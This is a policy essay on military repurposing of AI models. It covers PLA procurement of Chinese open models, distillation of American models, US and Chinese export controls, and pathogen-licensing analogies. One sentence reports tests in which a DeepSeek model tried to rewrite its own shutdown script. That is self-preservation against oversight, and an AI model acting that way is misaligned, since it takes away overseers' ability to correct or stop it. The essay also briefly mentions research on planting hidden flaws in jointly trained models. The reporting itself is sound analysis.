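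The administration has also created a voluntary procedure for reviewing models before release. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to offer their most advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. That month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the company did not think this process was best. A developer that depends on federal goodwill will find such a request hard to refuse, so the procedure is not fully voluntary in practice.

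These powers work on models that a company hosts. Anthropic could obey the June order within hours because every request for Fable 5 went through computers that it or its cloud partners controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights, no order could have recalled them. The US government had even less control over Zhipu's release. The Commerce Department had already placed Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts what Americans may sell to the company but does not stop it from publishing a model.

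## Chinese open models in the People's Liberation Army

The Chinese armed forces have been trying to buy Chinese open models since at least October 2024, when a military buyer issued a purchasing notice for Zhipu's GLM models to run on an office network where staff could adapt them for local use. Four months earlier, researchers had described ChatBIT, a military chatbot built on Meta's Llama. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China cite this notice and several later ones in their joint report of November 2026. Most of what outsiders know about the PLA's use of open models comes from such notices and from Chinese research papers.

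### What the purchasing notices ask for

The news agency IANS summarised the military records in *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). In January 2026 the PLA wanted servers for an "intelligent command information system" on which developers could work with DeepSeek and Qwen, Alibaba's model family. In May it asked for comments on a project to write software and build AI agents with four Chinese model families, all running on an internal network without internet access. In a notice of 2 July, it sought DeepSeek or Qwen to help draft medical records and support clinical decisions.

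The most worrying notice, dated 10 July, specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a closed network on which staff practise cyber operations. The buyer wanted the model to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. An army that only wanted to defend its own networks would also need realistic attacks to practise against, so the notice does not show whether the range is for attack or defence. Leitenberg had the same difficulty when he tried to tell offensive from defensive biological research in 1970.

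In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick had already described a March 2025 notice from a unit in Anhui province. It was also for a cyber range linked to DeepSeek and used the same two phrases. One buyer may have copied the other's wording, so the two notices together are only slightly better evidence than one.

McFaul and Bresnick found requests to use DeepSeek in a system to translate documents and analyse flight paths, in a control system for groups of uncrewed vehicles, and in tools for "psychological attack". In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory sought hardware to run a model it called DeepSeek-70B. This was almost certainly the version DeepSeek made by training one of Meta's Llama models on the outputs of its own R1. If so, the laboratory wanted to run a modified Llama model, and Meta's ban on military use did not deter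 it, just as it had not deterred ChatBIT's developers.

These notices are a tiny part of what the PLA buys. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a Jamestown Foundation study, found dozens of documents naming DeepSeek over six months, on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. An October 2025 Reuters report, carried by BusinessWorld, counted a dozen tenders naming DeepSeek that year and just one naming Qwen. Reuters could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen. The defence ministry, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer Reuters' questions about military use.

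### From a request to a working system

A procurement notice shows what a buyer wanted, but not whether the supplier delivered it or the unit kept using it. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the most systematic study of this kind of evidence. The researchers collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Most of those they analysed in detail had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and they concluded that many were probably trial purchases or prototypes. They warn that the requests do not show whether any resulting system was adopted by the PLA.

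The collection of PLA documents that Probasco and colleagues used leaves out classified purchases, so it may miss the most sensitive projects. Most of it also predates DeepSeek's rise in early 2025, so it is more useful for understanding how the PLA buys AI than how much it relies on any particular open model. Other researchers would struggle to check the collection because the documents are no longer online and are not cited individually.

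Contracts are stronger evidence than requests. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* analyses 2,857 AI-related awards. State-owned firms led the list of winners, but newer private suppliers had a substantial share, and close to three-quarters of the 338 winners CSET examined reported no state ownership. Cheung and Lau found that private companies had won most of the contracts for tools built on DeepSeek. One of the biggest contracts went to 100 Trust, a hardware maker in Shanxi province whose machines run mainly on Huawei chips. China Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM* reports that DataExa, a software company in Xiamen, also supplies the PLA's ground forces and launched a military version of OpenClaw, an autonomous AI agent, in March 2026.

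Direct evidence of use is rarer. In 2025 a senior engineer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who had worked on two of China's carrier-based fighters, said his team was using DeepSeek. The institute belongs to a state aviation group, not the PLA, and he was speaking publicly about a national success. Haver's judgement about the PLA's intelligence tools, in a study published by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future (2025), also covers models from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, but it is an analyst's estimate based largely on patents and papers.

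Cheung and Lau report that Chinese military researchers have their own doubts about the models. Experts at an army artillery academy judged DeepSeek's R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles. They thought V3 more suitable, but it reasoned less well and sometimes gave dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Other analysts worried that open-source parts of the system would expose code or let an enemy tamper with it. These remarks come from people who have tested the models or read the tests, and they suggest that the PLA is still working out what the models are good for.

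McFaul and Bresnick go further, writing that the PLA is "deploying those models for military use cases". But they also concede that public documents cannot support comprehensive claims about adoption, which is a better description of their evidence. Their article argued for tighter controls on chip exports and appeared just before a congressional committee was due to discuss them. Probasco's study shares two of its three authors with that article, and Jamestown and the House committees also relied on PLA purchasing records, so agreement among these sources is only partly independent confirmation.

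### Zhipu's visitors

The committees' most specific claim about a developer concerns Zhipu and does not come from purchasing records. An annex to their report describes several visits to the company's Beijing headquarters by people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force, the latest in August 2026. According to the committees, the bureau is understood to handle signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

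A channel could mean anything from a sales meeting to joint work on hacking tools. The PLA had been trying to buy GLM models for nearly two years, so some contact is to be expected. A cyber unit would also have had an obvious reason to visit in August, when Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find software flaws. The contact may look suspicious, but it does not show that the company did anything for the bureau. The report also has a classified annex, so the committees may know more than they published.

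The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) is mainly about American companies. The two Republican chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid billions to remove. The military records strengthen their case for keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work, which *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports as one of 12 recommendations. That measure might protect American networks, but it would not take any models away from the PLA.

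### An army and its suppliers under one government

Meta could not enforce its licence terms against the makers of ChatBIT, but it could say that they had broken them. It had its own reasons to object, and it had customers, regulators and a public in countries that disapproved of the PLA's conduct. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu answer to the same government as the PLA, which wants their models. If one of them forbade military use in its licence, it would have to sue the PLA in a Chinese court to enforce the ban. The suit would also go against military-civil fusion, a state policy that encourages civilian companies to work with the armed forces.

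Funding gives outsiders no leverage either. The NIH could keep Fouchier's experiments in Rotterdam on hold because it was paying for them, but the House committees report that the leading Chinese developers get support from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. The Chinese government is therefore funding the developers that supply its own army.

Western journals cannot control Chinese military research, since the researchers can publish in Chinese journals or not publish at all. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models, but that would not affect its own armed forces.

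Outside pressure could still affect a Chinese company that wants foreign customers, such as Alibaba. American firms might drop its Qwen models if they decided that military links made them too risky. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models for customer support, but it told the committees it had never paid a Chinese model developer, so Alibaba would lose no income if Airbnb stopped using them. A boycott might persuade a company to keep quiet about military work, but it could hardly persuade one to refuse to work for its own army.

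### Research papers on distillation

PLA researchers also use distillation to learn from American models whose weights they have never had. At the end of July 2026, Reuters published a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on the technique, reproduced in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, who had also written about ChatBIT, analysed over 60 of the papers. Reuters checked them and added about two dozen military-linked cases.

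Some of these papers use distillation only to make a model smaller. In 2024 researchers at the PLA's National University of Defence Technology shrank an image-processing model to fit on a drone, which could then analyse video and support targeting decisions after losing its radio link. The Academy of Military Sciences did similar work on a target-recognition model in simulated naval operations. Reuters does not describe either of the original models as American. Any army with small computers in its vehicles has reason to do this work, and it does not involve anyone else's terms of use.

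Other papers do involve American companies. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write training data for a model that classifies text. They proposed using the model to monitor social media, which is more a police or propaganda task than a military one. Anthropic told Reuters that it does not offer Claude commercially in China and monitors for violations. It added that a distilled model may lose the original's safeguards.

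The best-known example comes from PLA Unit 96941 in Beijing. *Code summarization based on large model knowledge distillation* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) deals with software that describes in plain language what computer code does. ChatGPT does this well, but programmers have to send it their code, which many organisations cannot accept. The team therefore trained a small open model on example summaries from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The 350-million-parameter model came close to GPT-3.5 on this task and could run on the unit's own machines.

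The PLA team's abstract follows, almost sentence by sentence, that of *Distilled GPT for Source Code Summarization* (Su and McMillan, 2023), by two computer scientists at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana. Su and McMillan had openly published the same idea, for the same reason and with the same teacher model, so the PLA team may have done little more than repeat it. The method looks like a military way of extracting an American company's work, but American academics supplied it and an American company supplied the teacher. No reviewer in either country would have had cause to stop a paper about summarising code.

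Accounts of the PLA paper also differ. Reuters calls Unit 96941 a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit, while Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's missiles. Reuters also reports that the team used GPT-3.5 to process sensitive military code, which would defeat the purpose of the project, but the PLA paper's abstract does not mention military code.

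Cheung's study also needs careful reading. He presents a paper from the University of Science and Technology of China as an attempt to hide that a model was copied, but its title and his own footnote describe a way to insert a hidden flaw into a model that several parties train together. In his notes, he also mixes up the titles and descriptions of three other papers. These errors do not overturn his general finding, because they do not affect the GPT-3.5 and Claude cases, but they do make his count of hostile projects hard to accept without checking each one.

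Chinese journals take a year or two to publish, so the papers describe experiments on the models of 2023 and 2024, and he regards them as a minimum. Even so, he concludes that distilling Western models is important to Chinese AI but "not decisive".

### The American advisory and China's reply

In the September 2026 advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, often through resellers that hide who the customer is. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. Five of the six (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu) make models that appear in the PLA's purchasing notices.

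Distillation therefore offers the PLA both a direct and an indirect route. A military team can collect a few thousand answers from an American model and train a small model for one job, or a company can do the same on a huge scale and publish a general model, which the PLA then downloads. The indirect route probably matters more, because it gives the PLA a capable model without any research of its own. But this route is an inference from two sets of documents. The agencies list legal work, creative writing and coaching among the skills DeepSeek targeted, and none of the listed skills is military.

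Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek trained its R1 and V3 models on data it distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of source models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1's release in January. They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But Fable 5 launched in June and was offline for most of that month, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, which would have left the company very little time. The agencies also say Moonshot distilled the smaller version of gpt-oss, which OpenAI had published for anyone to use. These problems don't clear the companies, but they do suggest that someone assembled the lists in a hurry.

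Moonshot had denied the charge in July, when the Trump administration first made it, and said Kimi K3 came from its own innovations. China's commerce ministry rejected the advisory the day after it appeared, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). A spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, said that some American firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

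The ministry is right that distillation is an ordinary technique, and the American agencies acknowledge that it can be legitimate. They object to disguised access and breach of terms, which the general defence of distillation doesn't address. Neither side's statement deals with the army. The PLA, China's foreign ministry, OpenAI and the Pentagon did not reply when Reuters asked about the military papers.

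### What closed weights still protect

Keeping the weights of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku secret did not stop military-linked researchers from getting something useful out of the models, but what they got was narrow. The code-summary model could not write an intelligence report, and copying broader abilities takes far more data, which gives the American company a chance to notice.

The three agencies recommend watching for accounts that use far more than a normal subscriber, sharing warnings between companies, and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Honest heavy users whom a company suspected by mistake would also get these worse answers. All three measures would probably fail against a small project like the PLA unit's, because a few thousand requests for code summaries look like ordinary use by a software firm.

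Terms of service are the remaining defence, and they have the same weakness as Meta's licence. Cheung describes an article by Han Shuo, a legal scholar at Xiangtan University, who reviewed the terms of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and found their bans on distillation practically unenforceable. Han argued that copyright protects how something is expressed, while distillation reproduces what a model can do. Han wants Beijing to create a compulsory licence that would let Chinese developers distil a foreign model for a set fee, even if its owner objected. If China adopted the idea, its courts would enforce the distiller's rights against the American company.

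## Controls on exports and physical inputs

Model licences and terms of service could not stop the PLA from using American models, nor can foreign review boards stop it from using Chinese ones. But an army needs computers to run a model, just as someone reading a paper on a pathogen needs the pathogen to apply the findings. Governments have long restricted who may hold or buy dangerous materials, and they require licences to export sensitive goods and information. These controls bind more people than grant conditions do, because they also apply to people without government funding.

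### Licences for pathogens

In 1995 an Ohio man named Larry Wayne Harris bought plague bacteria by mail from a supplier of laboratory cultures. Owning them was legal, so prosecutors could charge him only with fraud, for lying on the order. Congress responded in 1996 by telling health officials to regulate transfers of dangerous agents. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it extended the rules to possession.

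The CDC and the Agriculture Department run the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers several dozen pathogens and toxins. A laboratory must register before it holds any of them. The FBI checks everyone who will have access, and officials inspect the premises and approve each transfer between laboratories. Holding a listed agent without registering can bring five years in prison. The law applies equally to universities, private companies and amateurs.

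The program does not restrict scientific papers. In October 2005 *Science* published the study of the 1918 influenza virus that the NSABB had reviewed. The government added the reconstructed virus to the list that month, so American laboratories had to register to obtain it, though anyone could still read the study.

This division makes sense only if reading about a procedure is much easier than carrying it out. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews the evidence on whether AI has closed that gap. In a randomised study of 153 people, access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' success at laboratory tasks. In a separate, entirely computer-based study, novices with a model were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The studies measured different things, so their figures aren't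 directly comparable, and some researchers think experts have always overstated the barrier of practical skill. But the results so far favour controlling the physical steps.

The program is weaker against states because a government that wants a weapon can use its own culture collections and laboratories. For that reason, some 40 governments use the Australia Group to coordinate their export licences for pathogens and for equipment such as fermenters.

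### Checks on orders for synthetic DNA

Requiring a licence to possess a pathogen does little if someone can build the pathogen instead, as researchers did with the 1918 influenza virus. Companies that make DNA to order can help close this gap by comparing each order with known dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. Several large suppliers formed a consortium in 2009 and agreed to do this voluntarily. Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis a "critical control point" because it turns a design into a physical molecule, whoever or whatever produced the design.

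Two changes are weakening the screening of DNA orders. Laboratories can increasingly make DNA on their own benchtop machines, so some DNA is never ordered from a supplier. Many screening systems flag sequences that resemble known hazards, and AI tools can design sequences that function like those hazards without resembling them.

Those tools are mostly open. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that assessed 57 leading AI tools for biology in detail. More than four in five had at least one open-source component, and about 62 per cent of those the surveyors considered potentially dangerous were fully open. The July 2026 policy on life-science research exempts most such software, so American policy relies heavily on the synthesis step.

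Yet screening is still compulsory only for buyers with federal grants, and NTI wants Congress to close that gap. Members of Congress proposed a mandatory rule in 2023, but it failed. The case for one is strong because voluntary screening mostly inconveniences honest customers, while dishonest ones can look for a supplier that doesn't screen. The ban on military use in Llama's licence has the same weakness.

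### What a checklist misses

*Catching Bugs*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, examines the select agent program for lessons about AI. It describes the two fields as similar because in both, the government has less expertise than the people it regulates, the risks change quickly, and harm can arise during development as well as after release. It presents the program as a useful precedent for licensing AI at the development stage. A laboratory must register before it receives a pathogen, so the AI equivalent would be a licence to train a powerful model, required well before the developer decides whether to publish the weights.

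The researchers were more critical of regulation by checklist and preferred rules based on risk. A registered laboratory can complete every required step and still be dangerous. In 2014, staff at the CDC, which helps run the Federal Select Agent Program, sent out live anthrax.

Another difficulty with a checklist for AI is deciding what to put on it. Inspectors can identify the anthrax bacterium in any laboratory, but language models have no equivalent of species to list. The US government chose to count the arithmetic operations used in training.

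### The licence for model weights

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on exports of AI chips and model weights. The rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations to the export control list. Companies needed a licence to send these weights to almost any country. The main exception was for firms headquartered in a group of close allies, if they kept the weights in a secure facility outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

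BIS also tried to control weights outside the United States. The rule covered weights trained abroad on controlled American chips, as well as versions later fine-tuned or compressed. Companies that rent out computing power had to be alert to foreign customers training models above the threshold, and were to ask whether those customers meant to export the result. DNA suppliers do something similar when they check buyers.

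Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*, a law firm's summary, notes that the new entry did not control weights that are freely available to the public. BIS judged that, for the time being, the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks. It also left out closed models weaker than the best open model, since a foreign buyer refused the closed one could download the open one instead. A strong open release by a Chinese company could therefore have reduced what the American government controlled.

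American export rules have long had a similar exemption for publicly available information and fundamental research. Requiring a licence for information that anyone can already obtain would burden honest people without stopping anyone else. The Dutch government took the opposite view in 2012, when it demanded an export licence for a manuscript that Fouchier wanted to publish.

Both American exclusions favour full publication over careful sharing, as Fouchier and Kawaoka learned when they agreed to limit their readers. Under the 2025 rule, a developer would have needed a licence to give a very large model's weights to one vetted university in Brazil, but not to post the same weights on the internet.

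The exclusion is also harder to justify for AI, because only the computers remain to be controlled once a company has published weights.

The rule never took full effect. BIS had given companies 120 days, until 15 May, to comply with most of it (Faegre Drinker, *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, 2025). On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, arguing that it burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries.

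The administration's June 2026 order against Anthropic was the first known use of export law on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Heal Security, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the order rested partly on a regulation that lets BIS require a licence if a product might reach a foreign military intelligence service. If so, this is the closest American law has come to treating military repurposing of a language model as a reason for control.

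But that regulation covers only items under BIS's jurisdiction, which excludes published information. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that the licensing entry for weights, which BIS was not enforcing anyway, has so far not covered open models because nobody can contain them after publication. The government could therefore stop a foreign engineer in California from using Anthropic's model but had no similar way to stop a PLA intelligence unit from running a published one.

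### The advice to monitor open models

President Biden's 2023 executive order asked the Commerce Department whether to restrict open model weights. NTIA, an agency within the department, responded with a report in July 2024. The report's chapter *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* is named after the first of three options that officials considered, which was to restrict publication through bans, export controls, compulsory staged release or official approval of licences. The second was to monitor the field and prepare to act, and the third was to leave open models alone or promote them.

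Officials accepted that restrictions might slow countries that wanted to build on American models, and might make it harder to use a model trained on biological data to make a weapon. But they warned that outside researchers would be unable to examine models, and that talent and investment might move to countries with looser rules. If those countries kept publishing models, the risks would remain regardless of what the United States did. They added that size thresholds could miss some harms, since the models people use to make sexual images of children are far smaller than the report's "dual-use" ones.

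A restriction might not survive in court either. Some commenters to the NTIA argued that the First Amendment protects publishing weights, as some courts have held for computer code. Others disputed that any such general right exists. No court appears to have settled the question.

The NTIA recommended the second option because it found too little evidence to justify restrictions. It advised the government to collect more evidence, judge it against agreed signs of danger, and restrict particular models if they proved too dangerous by that measure. Officials admitted that monitoring would be expensive and might require companies to disclose information they would rather keep private.

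The NTIA's advice to monitor open models was reasonable in 2024, when the best of them were well behind the closed ones. NIST has since done some of this monitoring by testing Chinese open models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 for hacking ability. But unless developers let the government test a model earlier, monitoring can find a danger only after release, which is too late for open weights. The dangers the NTIA proposed to watch for also didn't include an army's routine use of a model.

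No American law or regulation since then appears to restrict publishing weights, and the Trump administration has encouraged the practice. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would have banned exports of AI technology to China, and critics thought the ban could cover open releases. The bill does not seem to have advanced.

Recent American proposals about open models mostly concern who in the United States uses Chinese models. A June 2025 bill would have kept Chinese AI out of federal agencies, and House committees later proposed a similar restriction for federal contractors. These measures aim to protect American networks, not to deny the PLA a capability.

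### How far chip controls reach

Chips are the closest AI equivalent to a listed pathogen because they are physical, a few companies make the best ones, and training a leading model takes thousands of them. The US rule restricting sales of advanced chips to China took effect on 7 October 2022 (Token Runner, *Beijing's Turn*, 2026). Officials justified it largely by citing the Chinese military's use of AI and supercomputers. Policy has changed direction several times since, and Reddie describes it as swinging "from one extreme to the other".

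Chip controls are only partly comparable to pathogen controls. The select agent program regulates possession, and its inspectors can enter a registered laboratory. Chip controls regulate sales across borders, and American inspectors have no general right to see who uses a chip once it is inside China. A Chinese company may also rent computing power in a third country or buy Huawei's chips.

Chip controls are best at slowing the training of very large models. They reach much less of what the makers of ChatBIT did, as the arithmetic makes clear. Training a model takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token of text. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, produce the model's prediction, and working out how to correct the weights takes about twice as many again. Meta trained Llama 2 13B, which has 13 billion parameters, on about two trillion tokens:

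6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.6 × 10²³ operations

Llama 2 13B's training compute was about 1/640 of the threshold in the 2025 rule. The original LLaMA-13B, which ChatBIT's makers almost certainly used, was trained on half as much text, so its training compute was about 1/1,300 of the threshold.

Fine-tuning takes far less computation. If each of ChatBIT's roughly 100,000 dialogue records contained 1,000 tokens and the team trained on the full set three times, fine-tuning took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. The times below assume 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which the United States has barred from sale to China, each running at about a third of its peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second.

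| Task | Operations | Time on 1,000 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model at the 2025 threshold | 10²⁶ | nearly 10 years |
| Training Llama 2 13B | 1.6 × 10²³ | 5 to 6 days |
| Training the original LLaMA-13B | 7.8 × 10²² | under 3 days |
| Fine-tuning LLaMA-13B on ChatBIT's data | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | about a minute |

A single H100 would need about 20 hours for the last task, and an older or weaker chip would need a few days or weeks. Even if the 20-hour estimate is off by a factor of ten, no plausible limit on chip sales would stop a military institute from fine-tuning a model of this size.

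Running the result is even easier. Developers usually store each parameter in 16 bits, but users can round it to four, with some loss of accuracy. At four bits each, 13 billion parameters take up 6.5 gigabytes, which fits in an ordinary laptop's memory.

BIS deliberately left a similar gap in the January 2025 rule. A buyer in most countries outside China could import the equivalent of up to about 1,700 H100s each year without a licence. On the same assumptions, these chips could train Llama 2 13B in a little over three days. BIS meant the rule to govern frontier AI, but less advanced models can still be useful to an army.

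Chips matter more for larger models. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and fills about 400 gigabytes even at four bits per parameter. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. A chip shortage would affect an army that wanted to give such a model to thousands of staff officers. The PLA asks for servers as well as models in its purchasing notices, so computing power is a cost to it. But a ministry of defence can usually pay more than a start-up can, and the Chinese government can give the army first claim on the country's chips.

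The controls may also have encouraged the releases that the PLA now uses. Webster points out that Chinese companies short of chips struggle to serve customers while training their next models. Publishing the weights lets customers run the model on their own machines. He lists other reasons for openness, including publicity, investment and the wish to undercut American prices, so chip controls are at most part of the explanation.

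### China's licences for its own releases

Beijing could block the release of the most capable Chinese open models, which Washington cannot do. Webster has no doubt that Beijing has this power, by law or otherwise, and infers that officials did not consider the release of models such as DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for openness in AI as well as security and control. Webster sees a tension between these goals that the government had not resolved.

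Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told Shen (2026), a reporter for the South China Morning Post, that China might follow the United States and decide that the strongest models are "too dangerous to be released, especially in open form". He doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a clampdown, because the state already watches the Chinese internet closely. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more likely cause.

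On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of exports that are banned or require a licence. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the official announcement, lists 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The proposal would ban exports of software that uses AI to write malicious code and require a licence to export AI that helps find software flaws. Both choices fit Webster's guess about cyberattacks. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the licence requirement would also cover models with more than two trillion parameters.

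The draft is lenient on open models but would ban exports of certain technology for working with pathogens outright. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said the controls would not cover technology already in the public domain through open release or academic papers. A company that wanted to publish a new model would receive an automatic licence almost as soon as it applied. The ministry called the pathogen ban a barrier to protect national biosecurity and described open AI as something to encourage.

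American and Chinese officials have made nearly the same exception for published weights. For new releases, the American rule would have let a developer publish without asking, while the Chinese draft requires an application, even if officials always grant it. In the Straits Times opinion column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke concluded that Beijing was not shutting off the supply but making clear that it could. Officials could later replace automatic approval with a real review, and by then they would have a record of who was publishing what.

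From the day of the announcement, companies had to register before exporting any of the listed technologies. Within a week, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered their open releases and overseas licensing, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Public comment closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have adopted a final list by early December.

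The two governments also treat remote access to models in opposite ways. The American order of June 2026 restricted foreigners' use of a model on Anthropic's servers. The Chinese ministry's spokesperson said that foreign access to a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface would not count as export, but that installing a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad would. The Chinese approach is more logical for governing military repurposing, because it applies controls at the point where the developer loses control of the model. An automatic licence for open releases removes most of that advantage.

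DeepSeek has set itself a stricter rule. Its 12-page risk policy, published on 3 December, requires separate approval before anyone can download a model that the company has cleared for its website. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the company will compare each candidate with the strongest open model available and with leading closed ones. About a week earlier, Concordia AI had reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12 per cent of tests with the provider's safeguards, which downloaded copies lack, and in 40 per cent without them.

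DeepSeek's own policy could delay a future open model, as Zhipu's precautions delayed GLM-5.3, but DeepSeek can change it. The policy also depends on comparison with rival models, as OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss did.

Neither the draft list nor DeepSeek's policy would keep a model from the Chinese armed forces. Export rules govern transfers out of China, so they don't apply when a PLA unit in Beijing installs DeepSeek on its own servers.

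## The argument over copying life-science review for AI

Some scholars have proposed several ways to apply biology's rules to AI, while others have warned that biology is the wrong model. They disagree partly because they have different dangers in mind. Biology's rules look much more suitable to people who fear terrorists using chatbots than to people who fear armies using AI to choose targets.

### Seven effects rewritten for language models

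The most literal proposal comes from Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), two researchers at CEA, the French atomic energy commission. In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, they argue that governments and developers should treat research on powerful language models as dual-use research of concern (DURC). They concede that almost anything can be misused, and that nobody blames the manufacturers of kitchen knives, which account for a large share of knife crime. They therefore reserve the label for technologies with a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm, and argue that language models qualify because they are general, inexpensive to copy and could cause unforeseen harms.

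To show how the framework would apply, they rewrote the NSABB's seven effects.

| Effect in biology | Version for language models |
|---|---|
| Makes an agent more harmful | Produces persuasive disinformation and deepfakes, or strengthens cyberattacks |
| Weakens immunity or a vaccine | Outpaces defences such as fact-checking and content moderation |
| Resists treatment or escapes detection | Behaves in ways that developers cannot predict or detect |
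| Spreads more easily | Disguises malicious code or text, and produces it faster than people can check |
| Infects new hosts | Lets many more people mount attacks, because copying a model is cheap |
| Makes a population more susceptible | Makes people and professions dependent on AI output |
| Creates a new agent or revives an extinct one | Develops new abilities that lead to new kinds of harm |

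They also make five recommendations. Developers should test models for deliberate abuse, have independent people probe them for unintended harm, and publish the results with the model. They should also train on better data, mark machine-written text with hidden watermarks, and avoid filtering language so heavily that it becomes sterile. Everyone involved, from programmers to users, should have a defined share of responsibility, so that researchers do not answer for everything a model later does.

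Testing is the most useful of these, and OpenAI did much of it before releasing gpt-oss. Watermarks would not hinder military repurposing, since an officer reading an intelligence summary already knows that a machine wrote it. Shared responsibility would have shifted the blame for ChatBIT from Meta to the Chinese institutes that built it, and Western courts could do little to hold them accountable.

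The rewritten effects do not distinguish one language model from another. Most biology experiments do not change which hosts a virus infects, so a reviewer can use that effect to pick out the few that do. But every successful language model is cheap to copy and makes people more dependent on AI. Grinbaum and Adomaitis therefore classify the whole field as DURC, whereas the NSABB deliberately kept its class small. A reviewer could not use these effects to explain why Anthropic should restrict Claude Mythos Preview while OpenAI could publish gpt-oss.

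Grinbaum and Adomaitis raise other objections themselves. They think earlier American guidance had no lasting impact on science partly because it asked biologists to imagine scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible". They also concede that private funding and foreign developers would put much of the field outside the framework's reach. They still see political value in the "dual-use" label, as a sign that society takes the technology seriously. President Biden's order had already applied that label to some models, and the order lasted only 15 months.

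They also leave civil and military dual use aside, saying that others have written plenty about it. That is reasonable in a short paper, but it means that the fullest attempt to copy DURC for language models offers no guidance on military use.

### A chatbot for staff officers and a model that finds targets

Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask whether publishing a particular kind of knowledge helps attackers or defenders more. They expect the answer to differ between fields, so they would not copy any one field's rules.

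Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or from one another, and whether they could use it. Publication therefore matters most for attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a result but could not have produced it. The questions about defenders are how many more people would work on a solution, whether one exists, and how hard it would be to spread. By these measures, publication helps defenders a lot in software and little with locks. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in master-key systems, and the only complete remedy was to replace the system in each building. Publication helps defenders least in nuclear engineering, since a centrifuge design does not help anyone build a better bunker.

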